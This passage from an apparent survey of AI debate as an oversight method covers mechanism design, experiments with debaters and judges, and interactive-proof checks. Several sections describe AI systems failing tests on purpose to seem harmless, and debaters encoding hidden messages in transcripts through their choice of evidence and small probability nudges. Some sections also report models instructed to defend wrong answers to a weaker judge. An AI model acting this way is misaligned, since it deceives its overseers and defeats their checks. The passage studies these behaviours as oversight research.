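Their principle covers actions as well as reports, because the system acts after it reports. The designer loses nothing by considering only rules under which the system truthfully reports its type and then carries out the action she recommends. She has to deter misreporting, disobedience and combinations of the two, such as failing a test on purpose to seem harmless and then doing something dangerous.

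To prove it, Bergemann and colleagues start from any rules and an equilibrium under them. The designer asks the system for its type, works out what a system of that type would have said and done under the original rules, and recommends the same action. Any system that can falsely claim to be t′ can also send every message t′ can, so it could have imitated t′ under the original rules. Because it could not gain by doing so in equilibrium, it cannot gain by lying about its type now.

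Suppose the designer uses test results to decide which actions to permit each system. Whether the tests help her depends on how ability and bias are related. If abler systems are less biased, she can give more freedom to those that pass harder tests. The able ones want to pass and the others can't, so she does as well as if she knew each system's ability and bias. If abler systems are more biased, she would like to restrict the ones that pass, but they would then fail on purpose. The best she can do is give every system the same permissions, which makes testing useless.

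In the main example of this order, whether one system can imitate another depends only on their abilities and information. Two systems with equal abilities and different goals can therefore imitate each other, and no test result is hard evidence of good intentions. The designer can learn about goals only by setting incentives that lead systems with different goals to behave differently.

Bergemann and colleagues' types also cover what a party can compute, since that is part of its ability. The comparison between evidence structures and proofs left this out. In the debate about RSA-2048, the dishonest party says that his opponent's argument contains an error but that he cannot find it. The judge cannot ask him to prove that he can't, because this kind of evidence never proves inability.

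### A correct verdict with a hidden message

A party may also want to tell the judge something unrelated to the verdict. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, separate a party's *task objective*, such as winning the debate, from a *latent objective* that it pursues through its choice of arguments. In their example, a party can prove that a bridge is unsafe while choosing evidence that also hints that the owner neglected maintenance.

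A simpler example in the same paper is a search for any one marked entry in a long list. Suppose a judge wants proof that a warehouse contains at least one damaged crate. The warehouse has two halls, one with three times as many damaged crates as the other. A party who checks crates at random until he finds a damaged one will name a crate in the worse hall three times out of four, so his answer gives some evidence of which hall is worse. If he chooses which hall to search, he can use that choice to signal anything he likes, such as which of two suppliers he wants the judge to distrust, and he never lies because the crate he names is always damaged.

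When a claim has several witnesses, a party can send a message through his choice of witness. Zero-knowledge proofs would not prevent this, because they only ensure that a party who follows the protocol reveals nothing beyond the truth of the claim. Where the protocol calls for random renamings of a graph, a dishonest party could instead choose renamings that encode his message.

Holland and colleagues measure how much a party can reveal in doubly-efficient debate with random human answers. The hidden message is a single yes-or-no fact. The yes-party adds a small amount Δ to every probability he states if the fact is true and subtracts it if it is false.

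When the Lipschitz constant K is 1, the judge's threshold for rejecting a probability is 1/600. Holland and colleagues prove that in this case a party who keeps Δ below 1/2,400 does almost as well as an honest one. For example, if the instructions lead to a yes 90 percent of the time, that party wins between about 88.7 and 91.3 percent of debates against an honest opponent.

Over T steps, the debate reveals at least an amount of information proportional to

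h × min{1, Δ²T},

where h measures how uncertain the reader was about the hidden fact. The square appears because the nudges shift the total number of yes results by about ΔT, while chance alone moves that total by about √T. The shift becomes visible once ΔT is as large as √T, or in other words once Δ²T reaches 1. At Δ = 1/2,400, this takes about 5.8 million steps. In a debate of a million steps, Δ²T is only about 0.17. The result also requires that no step be almost certain to come out one way.

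This measures what someone could learn from the full record. In the original protocol, the judge reads only a few entries, so she would probably miss the signal. The signal matters more if somebody keeps the record for auditing or uses it to train another system. Holland and colleagues recommend treating transcripts as outputs that can leak information.

A partial remedy is to let the opponent challenge the average of the party's errors over the last N steps. Random errors mostly cancel in an average, so the judge can use a stricter threshold, proportional to 1/√N. With N = 10,000 and K = 1, the threshold is 1/60,000 instead of 1/600. A party who nudges every step by 1/15,000 or more in the same direction wins at most one debate in 150, while an honest party still wins a true claim at least 60 percent of the time.

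The judge has to test every step in the window, so the debate saves her less work as the window gets longer. Holland and colleagues also say that the check limits only the strategy they studied and does not keep transcripts confidential. For instance, a party could alternate upward and downward nudges in a pattern known to the reader without changing the average.

### What each solution concept promises

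These results rely on different *solution concepts*, which are definitions of what counts as the outcome of a game. The usual one for games of evidence is *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, in which strategies are best replies at every point and beliefs fit the evidence. A *minimax* strategy gives a party the best result he can guarantee against any opponent, but it need not be dominant. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing at random guarantees an even result on average, but paper does better against someone who always plays rock.

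Rational proofs with one party or a team require only that every strategy with the highest average payment give the judge the right answer. For separately paid parties, Chen, McCauley and Singh use a *dominant strong sequential equilibrium*, which requires that each party's best move stay the same whatever he believes about how the game reached a point he did not expect.

| Solution concept | Where it applies | What it promises | To whom |
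|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect Bayesian equilibrium | Games of evidence in which nobody commits to a rule | No gain from changing strategy alone | Each player, if the others play the same equilibrium |
| Minimax | Refereed games and feature debates | A result that no opponent can reduce | Each party, and in a refereed game also the judge, if the party who is right plays well |
| Dominant strategy | Halving procedure, debate with a sensitivity limit | Honest play wins whatever the opponent does, though some protocols need repeated debates | The honest party, who need not predict his opponent |
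| Stackelberg guarantee | Prover-estimator debate | Some reply limits what each dishonest strategy can earn | The designer, if training finds that reply |
| Highest total payment | Rational proofs with one party or a team | The most profitable strategies all give the right answer | The judge, if the parties care only about her payments |
| Dominant strong sequential equilibrium | Rational proofs with separately paid parties | Each party's best play leads to the right answer, even after unexpected moves | The judge, if the parties do not collude |

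A guarantee may also cover only some of a game's equilibria. The bound in Collina and colleagues holds in all of them, so it doesn't matter which one the developers settle on. Bergemann and colleagues require only that the outcome the designer wants be one equilibrium, possibly among several. Under the same rules, AI systems might settle on an equilibrium she doesn't want. Bergemann and colleagues leave to future work the design of rules that would prevent this and could deter collusion.

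## Experiments with quoted evidence and with unaided reasoning

Only experiments can show whether real parties settle on the equilibrium that a designer wants. In most experiments on AI debate, the parties hold a text that the judge cannot see, and they help her by showing her parts of it. The debaters in the 2018 experiment on handwritten digits similarly held an image. In a smaller group of experiments, the judge sees everything the parties see, so they can help her only by reasoning better than she does. Debate has helped judges more reliably when the parties held information that the judge could not see.

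### Debates about a story the judge has not read

In the first experiments with hidden texts, two studies from 2022, people debated long passages for one or two turns. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) report in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that these debates did not significantly improve judges' accuracy.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had more success with longer debates. They recruited 19 people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team. The questions came from the QuALITY dataset, which Guan and Hou later used to test prover-estimator debate, and were about science fiction stories of about 28,000 characters. Two debaters could read the story, and one argued for the right answer and the other for a wrong one. Each turn was limited to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations.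 The software highlighted exact quotations, so the judge could tell which words came from the story.

In the economists' notation, the story is the type t, and M(t) includes every short passage that occurs in it. A quotation is hard evidence, but only that the words appear in the story. A debater can still misinterpret them, and no single quotation proves that something never happens in the story. The evidence is not normal, since a debater has no room to show everything he could prove.

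The judge gave a probability for each answer after every round and decided when to stop. Her score was

log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability she finally gave to the right answer and t is the number of times she asked for another round. Like the payments in rational proofs, this rule rewards her for reporting what she believes.

Michael and colleagues compared debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge questions a single party who argues for the wrong answer half the time. They also ran both formats with GPT-4 making the arguments. A few months later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same collection of stories, with language models as debaters and both people and models as judges. The strongest debater, GPT-4-Turbo, wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second model picked the most persuasive. A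 program marked each exact quotation as verified, and judges were told to trust only those.

| Parties | Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Judge reads the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (2023) | People | Not measured | 74% | 84% | About 92.5% (estimate) |
| GPT-4 (2023) | People | Not measured | 80% | 78% | About 92.5% (estimate) |
| GPT-4-Turbo (2024) | People | 60% | 78% | 88% | At least 89% (estimate) |
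| GPT-4-Turbo (2024) | Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

Michael and colleagues did not test judges without help, but in 91 percent of debates the judge began with a probability between 45 and 55 percent, which is close to guessing. The difference between debate and consultancy with human parties is significant (p = 0.04), but the conditions were not fully comparable because the researchers added consultancy only in the last months of the study and the participants changed over time.

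### What the quotations contributed

More quotation did not by itself make judges more accurate. In the 2023 experiment, human consultants revealed 5.8 percent of the story on average and human debaters only 3.5 percent, yet judges did worse with consultants. Dishonest consultants deceived the judge 40 percent of the time. Michael and colleagues found that in 52 percent of the judges' mistakes in consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, evidence that an opposing debater would have quoted. They suggest that a judge in a debate can give some weight to a claim made without a quotation, because an opponent who knew it was false would have attacked it.

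Judges' scores were less impressive than their accuracy. A judge who said 50 percent and stopped at once would score −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in human debate, but −1.24 in human consultancy and below −1 in both formats with GPT-4. They lost points by being too sure. Someone who always claimed 95 percent certainty and was right 74 percent of the time would average about −1.18 before any penalty for extra rounds, because each mistake would lose more than four points.

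Khan and colleagues tested the role of quotations with GPT-4-Turbo as both debater and judge. Debaters could only quote in one version, only argue in another, and do both in a third. Judges were least accurate with arguments alone and most accurate with quotations alone, in both debate and consultancy. Free text therefore helped the liar more than the honest party. A real interface would probably still need some argument, because people have to understand why a passage matters, so Khan and colleagues kept both quotations and arguments.

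Khan and colleagues explain that without verified quotations, a debater could invent a story in which their answer is right, and a judge who had not read the real one could not tell. Even when quotations were marked as verified or unverified, language-model judges sometimes believed the unverified ones, despite instructions to distrust them. The program that checks quotations against the source therefore plays the role of M(t) in the economic models, but the judge still has to respect its results. Khan and colleagues expect useful debates in other fields to need similar tools, such as simulators for mathematics or experimental data for physics.

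They also varied the debaters' skill. Judges chose the right answer more often as debaters became more persuasive, because the improvement helped the honest side more, but did worse as consultants became more persuasive. This supports the hope of Irving and colleagues that lying is harder than telling the truth in a debate, at least when there is evidence for the truth that debaters can quote.

Adding rounds did not help the language-model judges. The weaker ones, such as GPT-3.5-Turbo, became less accurate after the second round. In a refereed game, the rounds narrow the dispute to a single step that the judge can check. These debaters did not have to narrow the dispute, so another round mostly gave the judge more text to read.

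### When the judge can see the whole question

Kenton and colleagues asked whether debate would still help if the parties held no hidden text. They used 128 questions from each of nine sets. In three sets, the debaters could quote from an article that the judge could not see. In five, everyone saw the same question, on subjects including mathematics, logic and graduate-level science. The ninth combined text and images, also visible to everyone. Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 did the arguing, and the judges ranged from the much smaller Gemma 7B to Gemini Pro 1.5 itself.

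| Questions | Debate compared with consultancy | Debate compared with the judge answering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Article hidden from the judge | Better | Better, but no better than reading the article |
| Everything visible, text only | Better | Small advantage or none; significant with GPT-3.5 as judge (p = 0.037) |
| Everything visible, with images | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.11) |

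The middle column is weak evidence for debate. A consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, so listening to him may make the judge do worse, and Kenton and colleagues call consultancy a weak baseline. The last column shows whether the judge gains anything from the parties. She clearly gains when they can quote something she has not read, but gains little when they can only offer reasoning about a question she can already see.

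They suggest that this comparison may be unfair to debate because developers train models mostly to answer questions and rarely to judge arguments, so a model may be worse at judging than its general ability would imply. They had not yet trained judges for the task or run the same comparison with people.

They also let the parties choose their own side, which is closer to how people use AI systems. A single consultant who chose his answer convinced the judge equally often whether he was right or wrong. When he had an opponent, the judge followed his choice slightly less often if it was right and much less often if it was wrong. If developers trained a model on such verdicts, debate would therefore be less likely than a single consultant to reinforce the model's mistakes.

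People may have the same difficulty with a single model. According to *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), true and false claims were equally persuasive in conversations with language models when the person began with low confidence, but models were less successful at arguing for a falsehood when the person was already confident of the truth. That helps only people who already know the answer, who are the least likely to need tools for judging claims.

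### Messages that cost nothing and prove nothing

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, give a theoretical reason why debate may not help. They compare it to *cheap talk*, economists' term for messages that don't themselves affect the sender's payoff and that anyone can send whatever the truth is. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel introduced the standard model of cheap talk in 1982.

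Suppose a homeowner must decide whether to replace her roof, and 30 percent of roofs like hers need it. A roofer wants her to say yes and an insurer wants her to say no. Both have inspected the roof and may say anything. In one equilibrium, the roofer always describes rot and the insurer always denies it, whatever the roof's condition, so the homeowner learns nothing. She keeps the roof and is wrong 30 percent of the time. Economists call this a *babbling equilibrium*.

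In general, let X₀ be what the judge knows before the debate, including the debaters' first answers and reasons, and let R(X₀) be the lowest probability of error she can achieve from X₀ alone. Chen and colleagues prove that

min over J, max over e of Pr[J(X₀, M) ≠ Y] = R(X₀),

where J is the judge's rule, e is an equilibrium between the debaters under that rule, M is what they say and Y is the right answer. The judge can always ignore the debate, so the left side is at most R(X₀). The debaters can always babble, so it is at least R(X₀).

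The economists require a judge to act on any evidence she receives, but this rules out such outcomes only if some messages prove something. If the roofer can photograph rot only when there is rot, the homeowner can keep the roof unless she sees a photograph, and she will never be wrong.

Chen and colleagues present their result as a worst case and attribute the successful debates reported by Khan and colleagues and by Kenton and colleagues to better equilibria. But if both debaters know the answer and can send the same messages whatever it is, the problem affects every equilibrium. Whatever fixed rule the homeowner uses to decide, the roofer and the insurer play the same zero-sum game over a good roof as over a bad one. The value of the game is therefore the same for good and bad roofs, and the homeowner replaces both equally often. Successful debates must depend on something outside this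 model, such as verified quotations or lies being harder to defend than the truth.

The result is consistent with the theorems about refereed games. Provers in those games are also free to send any message, but the judge can read the input that determines the answer and lacks only the time to work it out.

### How competitive debate did at finding errors

To test their account, Chen and colleagues had language models decide whether answers written by GPT-4 contained a mistake. The tasks were writing mathematics problems to a specification, checking facts against a text, and deciding whether a question could be answered. The judge could see the whole task, and the same model served as both the judge and the first debater.

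They compared competitive debate with two alternatives. In the consensus version, the models revise their answers toward agreement. In the collaborative version, which Chen and colleagues designed, each model is told to add evidence that the other missed and to concede correct points. The scores below are F2 scores, which run from 0 to 100. They combine the share of mistakes caught with the share of alarms that are correct, giving more weight to the first.

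| First debater and judge | Second debater | Better debater alone | Competitive | Consensus | Collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 70B | 82.2 | 56.4 | 85.0 | 86.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o-mini | 82.2 | 80.2 | 85.5 | 86.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | 82.2 | 24.9 | 79.2 | 82.1 |

In each of these pairs, competitive debate did worse than one model working alone. Chen and colleagues found that the competing debaters often misstated the task's requirements and made overconfident claims. Babbling would leave an ideal judge no worse off, so these losses come from a judge who believed claims she should have ignored.

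However, a judge who called every answer wrong would score about 89, more than any method in the table, because about 62 percent of the answers contained a mistake. A high score may therefore show mainly that a method made the judge more willing to report errors. Competitive debate scored badly largely because it made the judge miss them. The experiment is better evidence that competitive debate can mislead a judge than that collaboration finds the truth.

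Other parts of the comparison also favor collaboration in ways that have little to do with incentives. Collaborative debaters skip the debate if their first answers agree, whereas competitive debaters always have to argue opposite sides. Letting competitive debaters skip the debate in the same way narrowed the gap without closing it. The experiment compares only instructions, since nobody rewarded or trained the models to collaborate. In the theory, Chen and colleagues judge competitive debate by its worst equilibrium and the other two formats by their best, which partly explains why competitive debate ranks last.

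When both debaters were copies of GPT-4o-mini, collaborative debate scored 80.9, below the 82.2 that one copy achieved alone. The method's gains seem to come from pooling models that make different mistakes, whereas AI debate usually sets a model against a copy of itself. Removing the program that verified quotations lowered the average score for Llama and GPT-4o-mini by less than 0.1 points. This fits the pattern in the earlier experiments, because the judge could already see the whole text and learned nothing new from a quotation.

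### Accepting a claim only after it passes checks

A judge who cannot rely on what a model says can rely on checks that a false claim is likely to fail. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) turns this idea into a protocol for one person and one language model. The model makes a claim, which then stays fixed, and the person asks for details and checks them. She accepts the claim once enough checks have passed, and rejects it if a check fails or she runs out of rounds first.

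Each check needs a known limit q on the chance that a false claim passes it when she does it correctly. She may also make mistakes, so let c be a lower limit on the chance that she carries out the check correctly. A false claim then passes with probability at most

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

She starts with an evidence value of 1 and divides it by q̄ after every passed check. To keep the probability of accepting a false claim at or below δ, she accepts when the value reaches 1/δ. Zhang and colleagues prove that this limit holds however the model adapts its answers. It holds because a false claim cannot increase the evidence value on average. The value rises by a factor of 1/q̄ if the claim passes a check and drops to 0 if it fails.

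The chance of wrongly rejecting a true claim also depends on the model. If an honest model gives a usable answer to a question with probability at least a, and a and c stay constant, a true claim survives K rounds with probability at least (a × c)ᴷ. Each extra check therefore helps the judge reject false claims but may also lead it to reject a true one.

One of their examples concerns a model's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organizer lists every requirement, such as no speaker having two sessions at once, and checks one at random in each round. If the list has 100 requirements and only one fails, a random check has a 1 percent chance of finding it. With δ at 5 percent and c at 90 percent, she needs more than 300 passed checks, far more than the 20 rounds Zhang and colleagues allow. In a debate, the opponent would name the speaker with the conflict.

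Checking a matrix product works better. A matrix is a table of numbers, and a quick random test, due to Rūsiņš Freivalds, catches a wrong product at least half the time. In an example where the person makes a mistake on fewer than 1 percent of tests, five tests reduce the chance of accepting a wrong product to about 3.3 percent. Multiplying the matrices by hand would be exact in principle, but the example assumes a 6.2 percent chance of error, which misses the 5 percent target. The test's advantage depends on assumed figures for how demanding each task is, and the full multiplication would also meet the target if it were half as demanding.

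The theorems concern hard evidence that is probabilistic, like the evidence a judge gets from the proof that two graphs differ. They do not extend to persuasive answers in conversation, because nobody knows how often a false claim would survive a free-form question.

### What the simulations measured

Zhang and colleagues also report simulations, but these do not test the protocol. A second language model acted as the judge, ran none of the prescribed checks and could accept an answer at any point. The researchers counted how often it accepted the first model's original answer unchanged.

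| Questions | Party | Judge | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | 2 of 45 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) |

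The weaker model was a useful filter on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, which is harder still, Haiku accepted wrong answers at least as often as right ones. The problem that Kenton and colleagues found therefore persists with models stronger than those of 2023 and 2024. A judge with nothing to check against can help on questions near its own level but may fail on harder ones.

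In a separate test on GPQA Diamond, the researchers told Sonnet the right answer and instructed it to defend a wrong one. Haiku accepted 12 of 198 wrong answers. It accepted 18 when the instructions added that the judge was a smaller model and that the defense should be convincing, though the difference could be due to chance. These results are encouraging, but they cover only two ways of lying. A model trained to lie might find better ones, and the theorem's guarantee has to hold against every way of lying.

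### Measuring the judge's limits

The hidden-text experiments put the judge in the same position as the judge in economic models. Khan and colleagues describe their judges as lacking information but otherwise as capable as the debaters, and the language-model judge answered 92.5 percent of the questions correctly after reading the story. Success in these experiments shows that opposed parties can select good evidence, but it shows little about whether they can guide a judge through reasoning that would take her too long to do alone.

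Kenton and colleagues come closer to the second question, but their judges differ from the debaters in several ways at once. A smaller model knows fewer facts, reasons less well and may read arguments less carefully. A judge that fails a science question may lack a fact found in a textbook, or may be unable to follow the steps of the reasoning. Accuracy alone does not distinguish these causes or show how many steps the judge can carry out and how many the question requires.

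A test closer to the theorems would fix how much the judge can read and compute while making the question longer, for example by asking for the sum of longer and longer lists. If debate works as the theory predicts, the judge's accuracy should hold steady while the accuracy of a judge working alone falls. The debaters would also have to follow rules that narrow the dispute to one step. The judges in these experiments usually read the whole transcript, and Khan and colleagues note that the original proposal was stricter because the judge had to decide only one part of the argument.

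The experiments above also use people or ready-made language models as debaters, while the theorems assume that the parties play well. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that there may be a dishonest strategy their debaters never discovered. In 46 percent of the wrong verdicts in their debates, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. Better debaters might therefore raise accuracy or lower it.

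Zhang and colleagues propose an experiment to measure a human judge's effort. One group would review a whole argument at once, a second would check small pieces of evidence from a fixed list, and a third would request the same pieces from a model. All three would have the same total time, including time spent choosing questions and finding evidence. Researchers would record which checks each person performed and whether she performed them correctly. Comparing the first two groups would show whether smaller steps help, and comparing the last two would show whether conversation with the model helps.
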